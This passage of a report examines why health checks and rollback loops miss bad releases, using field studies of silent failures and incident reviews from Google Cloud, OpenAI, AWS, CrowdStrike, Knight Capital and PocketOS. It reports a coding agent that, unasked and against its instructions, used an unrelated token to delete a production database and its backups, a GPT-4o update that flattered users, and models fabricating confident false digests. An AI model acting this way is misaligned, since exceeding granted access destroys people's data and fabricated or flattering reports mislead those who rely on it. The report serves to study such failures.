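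Health checks can miss weak signals even over a long window. If a fault normally occurs 100 times an hour with a standard deviation of 10, Gandalf flags it only above 140, so it misses a 30% rise. Kayenta can pass a canary that is 23% slower than the old version, even if the owners set a limit of 20%, because the measurements can be too noisy for the test to mark the metric as worse.

Gandalf lets developers adjust how much each type of fault counts. They might raise the weight to 10 for an error that usually indicates a bug, or lower it to 0.01 for a frequent timeout. In a test on releases from early 2019, Li and colleagues removed these adjustments for new types of fault, and recall fell by 73.2%. Much of Gandalf's success therefore depended on people who already knew which errors mattered.

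### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

The figures from Google and Microsoft describe their systems in 2018 and 2019. Meta, where every change to programs or settings must pass a health checker, has a more recent measurement. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* reports that the checker's false-positive rate fell from 12.1% to 2.7% over one year. Two senior engineers then classified 500 randomly chosen failures and found that the company's own figure was only slightly too low. Since they sampled failures, the rate is apparently the share of failed checks that were false alarms.

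This is good evidence that Meta's alarms became more trustworthy, but not that the checks caught more bad releases, because looser thresholds also reduce false alarms. Meta estimates recall for individual checks, but the paper gives no overall figure, and a sample of failed checks cannot include bad releases that passed. Meta labels its results partly by whether a team tried the same change again after a rollback. If it treats a successful retry as evidence of a false alarm, some labels will be wrong, because a bad release can also pass on a second attempt.

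Some false alarms come from changes to the measurement. *Backstitch* (2026) describes a release on June 11, 2026, after which the reported delay of a service rose by about 300% and its owner rolled it back. The release had included a new version of a monitoring library, which recorded its own periodic calls as customers' requests. Customers' actual requests were no slower. An automatic check on the same metric would have triggered the same mistaken rollback. A library that stopped recording slow requests could also cause a false pass.

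*Backstitch* also compares an audit's verdicts on repairs with how the repairs later performed in production. For one set of 27 repairs, engineers recorded the verdicts before they knew the outcomes. All 27 repairs worked; the audit gave verdicts on 23 and wrongly rejected 2 of them. Because no repair failed, the set can't be used to estimate how often the audit passes a bad repair, as *Backstitch* acknowledges.

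### More releases at the same rate of false passes

Coding agents, AI systems that write and change programs, now start many releases themselves. In June 2026, Vercel, which hosts websites and other applications, announced that they triggered more than half of the deployments on its platform, up from less than 3% six months earlier. Vercel sells tools for these agents, and its figure doesn't separate releases to customers from previews, which are temporary copies for trying out a change.

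Vercel also reports growth in total deployments, which a larger share for agents doesn't by itself imply. Its *Agentic Infrastructure*, an undated page from a time when the agents' share was just over 30%, says that weekly deployments had doubled in three months. Growth elsewhere may be slower. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites a study of more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, in which autonomous agents increased saved code changes by 180% but releases by only 30%.

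If the rate of false passes stays the same, their number grows in proportion to the number of releases. In the earlier example, 215 of 10,000 changes were false passes. At that rate, a team that makes 100 changes a week would have about two false passes a week, and a team that makes 1,000 would have about 22.

The share of bad releases may also rise. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026) simulates teams that use AI-generated code. In its high-capability team, the share of releases that fail rises from 1.8% to 3.2%, while planned releases increase from 17.5 to 19 a week. These are simulated figures that depend on the model's assumptions. If a real team doubled its releases and its share of bad ones rose by the same factor as in the simulation, a check that missed the same fraction of bad releases as before would let through about 3.6 times as many.

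More releases also make faults harder to trace, because more releases overlap on the same machines and engineers have less time to investigate each complaint. If engineers therefore find a smaller share of the false passes, measured recall can rise even though the check has not improved.

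## Field studies of failures that monitoring missed

A company's release records show a false pass only after somebody has discovered the harm. Researchers have studied silent failures more directly through users' bug reports and the reviews that engineers write after an incident, which show how real systems break without producing an error and how people eventually notice.

### Promises that distributed systems broke

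*Demystifying and Checking Silent Semantic Violations in Large Distributed Systems* (Lou, Jing and Huang, 2022) examines these failures in nine widely used programs that spread data or work over many machines. The programs include the databases Cassandra and MongoDB, the file system HDFS and the messaging system Kafka. In a silent semantic violation, a system breaks a guarantee about its behaviour but keeps running and reports no error. For example, a file system that guarantees three copies of every file may keep only two copies of some. General-purpose checks can often find a gray failure, because it causes timeouts or errors somewhere, but they won't find a missing copy.

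The nine projects' bug trackers held 38,786 tickets. Lou and colleagues randomly sampled 1,922 of the resolved server bugs with more than minor priority, and judged 747 of them to be potential failures in live use. Of these, 268 were silent. They analysed 109 of the silent failures in depth, preferring tickets with enough detail.

Silent failures made up between 20% (MongoDB) and 57% (Elasticsearch) of each system's potential production failures. The average across systems was 39%, and the share of all 747 failures combined was 36%. MongoDB's share may be low because it runs internal checks in production that crash the program when a condition does not hold, which makes an otherwise silent failure obvious. But MongoDB differs from the other systems in many ways, so this comparison is weak evidence for running such checks.

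Lou and colleagues sorted the 109 failures by where the broken promise came from:

| Source of the promise | Share | Example of a promise |
|---|---|---|
| Description of a command or function | 53% | After a program successfully cancels a notification, it stops receiving it |
| Documentation of internal behaviour | 24% | HDFS detects and rebuilds certain damaged blocks of data |
| A setting chosen by the user | 10% | HDFS applies a folder's access permissions to what is inside it |
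| An unwritten expectation | 13% | HBase's directory lists the server that actually holds the data |

Most of these promises were therefore written down, but in a form meant for people, which software can't check. In 68% of the failures, the broken promise had existed since the system's first stable release.

In 73% of the cases, the developers already had a test for the guarantee that was broken, but the test usually tried one sequence of requests with one configuration, and the failure needed another. For example, ZooKeeper, which helps programs on different machines coordinate, lets a program create a temporary entry that should disappear when the program disconnects. In one incident, a program crashed but its entry remained, so other programs kept trying to connect to the crashed program. Four unrelated bugs broke this guarantee at different times, and a test for one would not necessarily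 catch the others. One bug was a conflict between two simultaneous operations, and another appeared only when a server's clock changed unexpectedly.

In 40% of the cases, the system met its guarantee at first and violated it later. For instance, HDFS correctly placed copies of a file on different racks, but after some machines failed, all the copies ended up on one rack. A health check just after the file's creation would have passed. Maintenance, such as upgrading the system or removing a machine, triggered 23% of the failures. An operations agent may do such maintenance during a repair. Lou and colleagues recommend checking for violations both during and after maintenance.

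Developers gave 45% of the 109 failures one of the two highest priorities. In one of the Kafka failures, messages vanished after their senders received replies without errors, so a check on error codes would have counted those messages as successes.

In 34 of the tickets, users explained how they had noticed the problem, and each time they had seen something odd elsewhere. About a third saw errors in other requests, and the rest saw strange log entries, files or changes in performance. One Cassandra user stopped a migration in time after finding deletion markers in data from which they had never deleted anything, and called this "quite lucky". To make detection depend less on luck, Lou and colleagues built tools that turn existing tests into checks for live systems, and Souza, Lou and colleagues (2026) later did the same in *FlyCatcher*.

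### Twenty-two incidents in one AI agent system

Wu follows a single system in much more detail, a personal assistant that runs on one Mac, answers messages and sends its owner regular digests written by language models. Wu developed and operated it with the help of Anthropic's Claude. It had been in use since March 2026 and had about 40 scheduled jobs, 4,286 unit tests (tests of small pieces of code) and 827 other automatic checks.

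Between April 9 and June 2, Wu recorded 22 incidents in which the system failed while every automatic indicator looked normal. The study groups them by the way the error escaped notice:

| Class | Incidents | Silent for | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quirks of the computer or its software | 1, plus 6 smaller events | Hours to weeks | A text tool stopped on unusual characters and disabled a monitoring script for a week |
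| Wrong design assumptions | 4 | Days | A component looked for a file in the wrong places and ran without its filter for five days |
| Errors lost or stripped of their cause | 5 | Hours to days | An alert contained only "502: Bad Gateway", although the cause was a used-up quota |
| Fabrication | 4 | Hours to days | A model turned error messages into an industry analysis |
| Skipped steps and faulty diagnosis | 8 | Up to 60 days | Backups to an external disk failed for 60 days |

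The durations are approximate. Wu gives the overall range as 13 hours to 60 days, but also describes a nine-hour outage in which every alarm failed, and 67 automatic checks that tested nothing for months. The checks stored their code in a field that the checking program did not read, so it ran an empty instruction each time and recorded a pass. Wu discovered this only after deliberately breaking something to test a new check and seeing the check pass.

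In one 13-hour incident, the agent itself caused the failure. After finishing a task, it wrote "task complete" in a file called HEARTBEAT.md, apparently as a note. The surrounding software treated any text in that file as an instruction to answer messages with a fixed acknowledgement unless something needed attention. Another component removed the acknowledgement before sending the reply, so the owner received nothing. Every component worked as designed, and the file-writing command had succeeded.

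The 60-day backup failure lasted so long partly because the diagnostic tools had the same fault as the backup. The Mac's security settings blocked scheduled programs from reading the disk. They also blocked the tools Wu used to investigate, which returned empty results that the system recorded as normal. Wu tested and rejected six explanations before finding the refusals in the operating system's log.

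A person reading the assistant's messages found about 70% of the failures, for example because a digest seemed shallow or an expected analysis had not arrived. Others were found when code that had worked in development ran on the actual Mac, or when one automatic check examined another. Wu gives only rough shares for these routes. Unit tests found almost none of the failures, but this follows from how the failures were selected, because a fault caught by a test before release would not have become a silent incident.

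The same selection affects Wu's audit of the first 15 incidents. Any incident that the existing checks had prevented would not be on the list, so the audit can't measure how often those checks worked. It is more informative about why they failed. None of them could have fully caught any of the 15 incidents, although two could have given a partial warning. In 12 cases, nobody had thought of checking for the relevant kind of problem. The checks added afterwards would at least partly block a repeat in 13 cases.

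### Convincing false reports

Wu's four cases of fabrication are the "fail-plausible" failures mentioned earlier. Where a gray failure gives the monitor no signal, these give it a false one. The best-documented case unfolded as follows:

1. A malformed character in some collected text cut off a request to a language model, and the server returned an error.
2. A logging function wrote the error message to the channel that the script used for its results, so the script saved the message as a finding.
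3. Another request asked a model to find themes across the findings. The model wrote a confident analysis of a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
4. The system sent this analysis to the owner as a routine digest.

The most important part of the repair was a single change that sent error messages to a separate channel.

In another case, the system saved one of its own alerts as part of the owner's chat. When the owner later asked an unrelated question, the model replied with instructions to change the Mac's security settings. In a third case, a digest announced a software release that had not happened. In the remaining case, a model request failed, and a simple fallback script, not a language model, sent leftover headings as a weekly review and recorded that the model had run. This last case shows that ordinary software can produce the same effect, although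 Wu considers this class of failure specific to systems built on language models.

False reports are harder for a rollback loop to catch than missing ones. A well-designed check can fail when a report is missing, but a fluent false report passes any check that tests only whether a report arrived or has the right length and format. Suppose the shop's operations agent asks for invoicing's failed connections after a repair and receives an error page. If the agent summarises the page as "no failed connections", a health check that reads the summary will pass. A check that counts the connections itself would not depend on the summary.

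### A release gate that passed without running its checks

A monitor can also produce a false signal through simple arithmetic. Jeon (2026), in *Silent Success*, describes a release gate, a set of automatic checks that a new version had to pass. The software behind it searched stored sensor readings for certain conditions. On one run, the gate worked like this:

1. A database that some checks needed was not ready. The pipeline waited for another database to start, but not for this one.
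2. The step that loaded test data received an error, turned it into a warning and continued.
3. Each check that needed the database recorded no result, and the gate marked it as unavailable.
4. The gate left the unavailable checks out of its calculation. Neither of its two checks for false alarms had run, and only six of its eight consistency checks had.
5. One rule counted the violations among the remaining results and passed if there were none. An empty list contains no violations, so it passed.
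6. Another rule combined the remaining results into one answer and failed only if that answer was "false". An empty list gave "no answer", which is not "false", so this rule would also pass if nothing had run.

The gate reported a pass after 48 seconds. It finished quickly because it had skipped much of its work, but a short run could easily be mistaken for a sign of health. Builds kept passing this way for about two weeks.

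The repair added a third result, "unable to determine", which blocks the release. The gate also began to compare the number of checks that ran with the number that should have run. It takes the expected number from the list of checks, so the number stays correct when somebody adds one. The next build failed because the gate was still running only six of its eight consistency checks. It passed again only after the team fixed the missing parts.

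Counting the checks is stricter than Kayenta's default rule for missing data, under which a run with six of eight checks could still pass.

Even the repaired gate did not block a release if a check ran but missed the condition it was meant to detect. Separate work showed that one detector exceeded its threshold by only 0.000177 percentage points, so a slight change in the data could have stopped it from working, and the gate would still have passed.

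### Easy to expose, but nobody looked

Jeon collected eight more cases in which people or programs treated a description of a system as proof of its actual state. Two are directly relevant to rollback.

In one case, Jeon had saved copies of a database. The files existed, had plausible sizes and matched their recorded hashes, which are short codes that change if a file's contents change. None of them could be loaded, because the software had saved some characters in the wrong form. The first attempt to restore them into an empty database revealed the fault within seconds. A rollback loop that only checked that a saved state existed would have accepted these files.

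The other case concerned vLLM, a program that runs language models. It kept a count of free places in a cache with room for 8,192. At every step it added 1,500 to the count, although no places had become free. The first reading was still 8,192, so a check at that moment would have correctly found nothing wrong. By the sixth reading the count was 15,692, and the program would accept an input too large for the cache.

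Jeon reports that a single query, command or comparison would have exposed seven of the nine cases. The other two were a database table that did not match its description, which took two queries to expose, and the saved copies, which took a trial restore. Jeon concludes that the checks would have taken little effort, but that nobody had a reason to run them.

This conclusion needs some qualification. The release gate was there to look for problems and did so on every build, but it never compared the number of checks that had run with the number expected. A query is also easy only once somebody knows which one to run. Before the failure, the same team could have asked thousands of other easy questions, most of which would have found nothing. Jeon acknowledges that the choice of question for each case is a matter of interpretation.

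Knowing about the problem did not prevent it either. Jeon lists eleven occasions during the work when a tool or text meant to prevent this kind of error contained one. For example, the file for an automatic check that was supposed to run before every saved change to the project was in place, but nobody had switched on the setting to run it.

### Loud and silent failures

*Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) classifies failures in gateways, programs that pass requests from applications to several language model providers. It lists three loud failures and two silent ones. A loud failure produces a signal in ordinary monitoring, such as a server error, a crash or a failed health check. A silent failure returns the success code 200 and passes the standard health checks, but the user gets a wrong result.

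One of the silent failures appeared when Pandey and Singh tested whether conversations kept their context when a gateway switched providers. Nearly all of them did with five conversations at a time, but only about 28% did with 100, because the conversations shared one store of past messages and overwrote each other's entries. Every request still returned code 200, and only a measure of whether the replies fitted the conversation showed a problem. A canary with little traffic could also miss such a fault, since it was rare with five conversations at a time.

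A failure can go undetected when it happens and cause a visible error later. In one case, a gateway gave several of a model's commands the same number, so the receiving program joined them into one unusable text. The error appeared only at the next turn of the conversation, where it looked like a network problem. A rollback at that point might reverse a harmless recent change and leave the cause in place.

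Adding another standard metric may not be enough to catch the failures that monitoring misses. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) cites a study by Pandey in which no standard metric detected more than two of seven kinds of failure in AI agents. In one case, accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five measurement periods while the variety of the system's answers fell by a factor of 6.5.

Pandey and Singh call silent failures the most severe kind in this type of software. Five cases are too few to support that ranking. One of the loud failures locked customers out until somebody reset a counter by hand, which may well be worse than a few damaged conversations.

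### What is missing from the collections

All these studies miss the failures that nobody noticed, because those failures were never reported. Lou and colleagues point this out about their own sample, and Pandey and Singh expect bug trackers to contain too few silent failures for the same reason.

The 39% average found by Lou and colleagues is the silent share of reported failures, and the share among all failures could be higher or lower. Suppose a system has 1,000 failures, half of them silent. If users report 80% of the loud failures and 40% of the silent ones, there will be 400 loud reports and 200 silent ones, so silent failures will make up only a third of the reports. But users may also ignore crashes that a restart fixes. If they report only 20% of the loud failures and still report 40% of the silent ones, silent failures will make up two thirds of the reports.

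The 39% is also not a rate per change. Calculating a rate of false passes would require knowing how many changes each system had received and how many of them were bad. The earlier example with 10,000 changes assumed that 40% of the bad ones affected no metric. The similarity between the two figures is a coincidence and doesn't support that assumption, because Lou and colleagues studied software bugs, and many of those failures began long after the change that introduced the bug.

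Reported durations have a similar problem. The longest failure in Wu's study went unnoticed for 60 days, but the system was only about three months old, so the study could not have recorded a much longer one. It also omits any failure still hidden in June.

The studies also differ in how far their results apply elsewhere. Lou and colleagues deliberately chose nine mature, widely used systems, but they drew the tickets for each at random, and several people reviewed each case. Wu covers one system, and the people and software that operated it also classified its failures. An unusually attentive owner could account for the 70% of failures that a person noticed. Six of Jeon's nine cases come from one engagement, a seventh from writing the paper, and the other two from outside projects where Jeon was already looking for this kind of error. The conversation failure in *Failure Atlas* arose in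 its authors' own test software, not in a service with customers. These cases are good evidence that such failures occur and show how they work, but counting the cases doesn't show how common the failures are.

To estimate a rate, researchers need a fixed set of cases and must also count those without a failure. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) partly does this. It examined 1,030 recorded runs of seven AI agent frameworks on two sets of security tasks and confirmed 170 silent failures, about one for every six runs. That figure applies only to those tasks and frameworks, and it excludes failures the researchers did not recognise. For systems in live use, Jeon recommends choosing the projects in advance and having people who were not selecting for failures examine them. In a rollback loop, the equivalent would be a random audit like the one suggested for Gandalf's approvals,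 carried out by somebody who didn't design the health checks.

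## Incident reports where the check or the rollback failed

Bug reports show what kinds of failure monitoring misses, but few describe a failure from the change to the repair. Reports on large outages often do, so they can show which step of the loop failed. A different step failed in each of these six incidents, and people had to intervene each time to end the harm.

| Incident | What failed | Who reversed it |
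|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | A staged release passed code that had not yet run | Engineers switched the faulty code off |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No release test measured the harm | Engineers restored the previous model |
| AWS, October 2025 | Health checks failed on working machines, and software removed them | Engineers turned off part of the automatic response |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Crashed computers could not fetch the correction | Engineers withdrew the file, and many computers needed repair by hand |
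| Knight Capital, August 2012 | The rollback brought back dangerous code | Staff removed the new version by hand, which made things worse |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | One command deleted a database along with its backups | The hosting company later recovered the data |

### Google Cloud: code that had not yet run

On June 12, 2025, requests to Google Cloud began to fail around the world because of a program that Google had changed two weeks earlier. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from one of the affected customers, includes Google's full incident report. The program, Service Control, decides whether each request is authorised and within the customer's quota. It runs separately in every region and reads its policies from a regional database. The failure developed as follows:

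- **May 29:** Google adds code for a new kind of quota check and releases it region by region. The code runs only if a certain kind of policy exists, and none does yet.
- **June 12, about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time:** A new policy enters the databases with some fields left blank by mistake. Within seconds the databases copy it worldwide. The new code cannot handle a blank field, so Service Control crashes in every region, restarts and crashes again.
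- **10 minutes later:** Engineers know the cause.
- **25 minutes:** They are ready to use a "red button", a switch that Google had built in advance to turn this code off.
- **40 minutes:** The switch has taken effect everywhere, and the smaller regions start to recover.

According to Google's first short report, reproduced in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025), the problem was under control in every region but one by 12:48, about two hours after it started. The last region, us-central1, took longer because all the restarting copies of Service Control overloaded its database.

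Google does not list the metrics it checked during the staged release, but a check on crashes or errors would have passed in every region. No amount of ordinary traffic could reach the faulty code, whereas in the earlier refund example a larger canary would eventually have received a refund request and exposed the fault. An observation window would have had to last 14 days, much longer than the four or five working days of a normal release at Amazon.

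Automatic rollback would also have struggled to identify which change to reverse. The policy was the latest change when the crashes began, while the faulty program had been running for two weeks. Deleting the policy might also have ended the crashes, but the next policy of the same kind could have restarted them. The engineers needed ten minutes to find the cause and work out which switch to use, and then they used it by hand.

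According to Google, a feature flag, which turns new code on gradually starting with the company's internal projects, would have exposed the fault before it reached customers. But the crash required both the new code and a policy with blank fields, so the flag would have worked only if one of those projects had also received such a policy. Releasing the policy data in stages looks like the surer remedy. If Google had sent the policy to one region first and held it there for a few minutes, the crashes would have stayed in that region.

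Google promised both measures. It also plans to let requests through when this part of Service Control fails, which would keep customers' services running but could let some customers exceed their quotas.

The outage also disabled some of the tools for detecting and reporting it. Google could not post its first notice for about an hour because the system behind its status page was down. Some customers' monitoring also stopped because it ran on Google Cloud. A rollback loop that runs its health checks on the system it is changing can lose those checks in the same way. If it also treats missing data as a pass, it could commit the change that caused the outage.

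### OpenAI: a harm that no release test measured

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. Besides flattering people, it confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the tests that came before the release:

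| Test | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Trial with a small share of users | Thumbs up or down, preferences between answers, patterns of use | Users seemed to like the model |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | No failure reported |
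| Expert testers | How the model felt in use | Some found it slightly "off" |

None of the tests used to approve a release tracked sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk before and had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The testers who had doubts talked mostly about tone and style, and OpenAI chose to rely on the good test results over their impressions.

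More users in the trial would not have changed the result, because the trial measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. The update had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal in training, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. The same kind of feedback therefore helped both to shape the model and to approve it, and the check failed in the way Goodhart's law would suggest.

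The rollback was manual. OpenAI finished the release on Friday, April 25, watched early use over the weekend, and by Sunday was sure something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. This change quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday OpenAI began to restore the previous model, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

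OpenAI said it was adding the obvious missing check, a test for sycophancy that could block a release. It also committed to blocking a release on testers' impressions alone, even when the metrics look good. This rule would have stopped the April update, but it is hard to know how many harmless updates it would also block, because OpenAI does not report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be harmless.

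### AWS: health checks that removed working machines

At AWS, health checks failed on working machines and the automatic response did the damage, whereas in the first two incidents the checks passed when they should have failed. This happened during a long outage in Northern Virginia on October 19 and 20, 2025, described in AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025).

The outage itself began with a different check, whose result had gone out of date. DynamoDB, a database service, relies on software to update its entries in DNS, the internet's directory of addresses. One program writes plans for sending traffic to DynamoDB's machines, and three others apply the plans. Before applying a plan, each of the three checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied.

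Shortly before midnight, one of the programs ran unusually slowly. By the time it reached DynamoDB's main entry, another program had already applied a newer plan there. The slow program's check, made at the start, was now out of date, so the program overwrote the newer plan with its old one. The faster program then deleted the old plan in a routine clean-up, which left the main entry without any addresses. The software could not repair this, so engineers restored the entry by 2:25 a.m. A second check immediately before the write would have made the error much less likely.

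While DynamoDB was down, AWS could not start new virtual machines normally. Once it could, a backlog delayed their network settings. This affected load balancers, which spread requests over many machines, because a separate system regularly checks those machines and removes any that fail. The second failure went through these stages on the morning of October 20:

1. From 5:30 a.m., some customers see more connection errors. The health-check system is putting new virtual machines into service before their network settings have fully arrived, so some checks fail although the load balancer and the machines behind it are healthy.
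2. Software removes the machines that failed and brings them back when the next check passes. The constant switching overloads the health-check system and delays its checks.
3. The delays trigger a stronger automatic response, which stops sending traffic to a load balancer's capacity in a whole availability zone, a separate group of data centres.
4. AWS's monitoring detects the problem at 6:52. At 9:36, engineers turn off the stronger response, the healthy machines return to service and the connection errors end.
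5. The engineers turn it back on at 2:09 p.m., after the virtual machines have recovered.

The failed checks also caused the shutdown of machines behind Lambda, which runs customers' programs. They disrupted Amazon's call-centre service too, and some people who phoned companies that use it heard busy tones or error messages.

A false alarm in a release loop usually just delays the release, because the rollback restores a version that worked. A load balancer can only remove machines and send their traffic to the others. Suppose six machines each run at 60% of capacity, and false alarms remove three. The remaining three would have to run at 120%, so customers' requests would start to fail even though all six machines work.

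AWS plans to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when failed checks trigger the stronger response. In the example, a rule that at least four machines must stay in service would keep the load at 90%. But if three machines are really broken, the rule keeps one of them in service, and a quarter of requests go to it. Without the rule, the three good machines could have handled about 83% of the requests, so customers would be slightly worse off with it. The rule helps overall only if mass failures of the check are common enough compared with mass failures of the machines, and AWS gives no figures for either.

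### CrowdStrike: a correction that could not reach the computers

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows and loads early when a computer starts. On July 19, 2024, a faulty update to its detection rules sent more than 8 million Windows computers into restart loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this did little to help computers that had already crashed.

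CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) gives the sequence of events:

- **February 28:** A new version of the software introduces a new type of detection rule.
- **March 5:** The new type passes a stress test, and the first rule of this type goes out to customers. Three more follow in April, all without trouble.
- **July 19, 04:09 UTC:** CrowdStrike sends out two further rules, and the computers that receive them crash.
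- **05:27 UTC:** CrowdStrike withdraws the faulty update. Computers that connect after this are safe.

The fault had been present since February. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the definition of the new rule type listed 21 input values, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. The earlier rules and the tests used a wildcard, which accepts anything, for the 21st value, so the software never had to read it. One of the July rules required a specific 21st value, so the software tried to read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed.

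A program called the Content Validator had checked the July rules against the definition, which specified 21 values. It passed the rules because they matched the definition, but the software did not match the rules or the definition.

CrowdStrike also relied on the success of four earlier rules of this type, but only the July rule used the missing value. Even if all five had been alike, four successes in a row would rule out only failure rates above about 53%, with 95% confidence.

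CrowdStrike already released new versions of its security software in stages, first internally and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Detection rules skipped these stages because they had to keep up with new attacks and counted as data, not code. Google's blank policy also skipped the stages that Google's program went through.

CrowdStrike's engineers reverted the update manually, but *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) warned customers that some computers might be "unable to stay online" to receive the correction. It told customers to restart these computers to give them a chance to download the corrected file before crashing again. A later version of the alert advised plugging in a network cable first, because a wired connection starts up faster. If that failed, somebody had to start the computer in a special recovery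 mode and repair it by hand. By July 29, ten days after the update, the number of Windows computers online was back to about 99% of its usual level.

The rollback required the computer to run long enough to connect and download a file, and the crash prevented that. If each computer had kept a copy of the previous rules, and a simple program to restore them after two failed starts, the rollback would not have needed the network. CrowdStrike's published plans include tests of rollback, but not this kind of local recovery.

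CrowdStrike's main remedy is to release rules in stages, starting with a canary and waiting after each stage. That would have limited the number of crashes without making them easier to repair. If the first stage had included 1% of the computers that crashed, about 80,000 computers would still have needed repair. Loading the July file on a single test computer with the real software would probably have exposed the fault before anyone outside CrowdStrike received it. CrowdStrike now tests every new rule this way, whereas it previously tested only the first rule of each type.

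### Knight Capital: a rollback that spread the fault

Rolling back assumes that the old version is safe to run, which was no longer true at the US trading firm Knight Capital. On August 1, 2012, a faulty release sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. This account comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stock trading. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

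The release was for a program that split customers' large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to the market. The program still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the code that signaled to Power Peg that a parent order was complete, and did not retest the function. After that, Power Peg would send child orders without end if anything activated it.

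The new release was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused Power Peg's flag, a marker on an order that determined which function the program ran. Knight installed the new version in stages from July 27, but a technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When trading began at 9:30 a.m. on August 1, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the flag activated Power Peg on the eighth.

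Staff tried several things to stop the orders, including a rollback. They removed the new version from the seven servers where it worked, which left Power Peg in place there too. Orders with the flag kept arriving, so the fault spread from one server to the others. The SEC does not say how much of the loss came from the rollback.

The old version had been harmless in July because no orders carried the flag. By August 1, customers' orders carried it, so going back to the old version was no longer safe. A rollback loop has the same problem whenever other programs have already adapted to a new version, for example by sending requests in a format that the old version misreads.

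Knight had no automatic health check that could have stopped the program. It did have three signals that something was wrong:

- **E-mails:** From about 8:01 a.m., a system sent 97 automatic messages with the error "Power Peg disabled" to a group of staff. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.
- **A screen of trading positions:** Senior staff saw the positions grow when the market opened. The screen did not show the permitted limits or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when there were many trades.
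- **A limit on one account:** The unwanted shares collected in an account with a limit of $2 million, but no software stopped trading when the account exceeded it.

Knight ended with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, counting both shares bought and shares sold short. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in less than a second. A limit at that level that stopped orders automatically would have prevented nearly all of the loss, without a diagnosis and whichever version the servers were running.

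The SEC also suggests simpler measures. A second technician could have noticed that the deployment had missed a server, and the program could have compared the orders it sent with those it received. That comparison would have shown 212 parent orders coming in and millions of child orders going out. Staff also had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Disconnecting it would have been safer than a rollback, because no one would have needed to know which version was at fault.

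### PocketOS: a database and its backups deleted together

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings and payments. On Friday, April 24, 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's production database, the one its customers were using. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, written while the data were still missing, PocketOS's founder, Crane, blames both Cursor and Railway, the company that hosted the database. Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

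1. The agent is working on a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for trying things out, when a login fails because its credentials do not match.
2. It decides to fix this by deleting a volume, the disk space that holds a database. Nobody has asked it to.
3. It finds an access token, a kind of password for programs, in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses.
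4. It sends Railway one command to delete the volume, which turns out to belong to production. The deletion takes nine seconds, and the backups disappear with it.
5. Within ten minutes, Crane has contacted Railway's chief executive. More than 30 hours later, Railway still cannot tell him whether it can recover the data.

PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars that the rental companies had no bookings for, and Crane spent the day reconstructing records from payments, calendars and e-mails.

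Railway later recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reports, so Crane was wrong to believe they were gone. According to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps separate emergency copies for every customer at another site, and the deletion had made the customer's own backups "look unavailable". He does not say which copy Railway used. For at least the first 30 hours, PocketOS had no recent saved state that it could restore on its own.

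The system checked only that the agent's token was valid, which it was. It did not check whether the volume was in use or belonged to production. A health check after the deletion would have correctly failed right away, but a rollback loop that relied on those backups would have had nothing to restore.

The agent also had written instructions not to run destructive commands unless a user asked for them. When Crane asked why it had made the deletion, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The model wrote this explanation afterwards, so it is weak evidence of what led to the command. Still, the instructions did not prevent the deletion. Software that blocks certain commands, like the filter in STRATUS, does not depend on the model following instructions.

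Railway already kept volumes deleted on its website recoverable for 48 hours, which would probably have been enough, but deletions by programs took effect immediately. Another customer had lost a volume this way on April 13, and a Railway employee confirmed in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that such deletions were permanent. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletions by programs and to the deletion of backups. Crane noticed the loss within minutes, so a one-hour delay would have been long enough.

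Crane writes that every Railway token gives full access. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers tokens limited to a single project or environment, but concedes that its website did not make the choice obvious. Those limits restrict where a token works. Neither account describes a Railway token that can manage web addresses but cannot delete anything, which is what Crane thought he had.

Whether the same credentials can delete every backup matters more for a rollback loop than how many backups exist. A second backup in another city would not have helped PocketOS if the agent's token could have deleted it too. The emergency copies were safer because Railway controlled them, outside the customer's account.

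### How often the same loops worked

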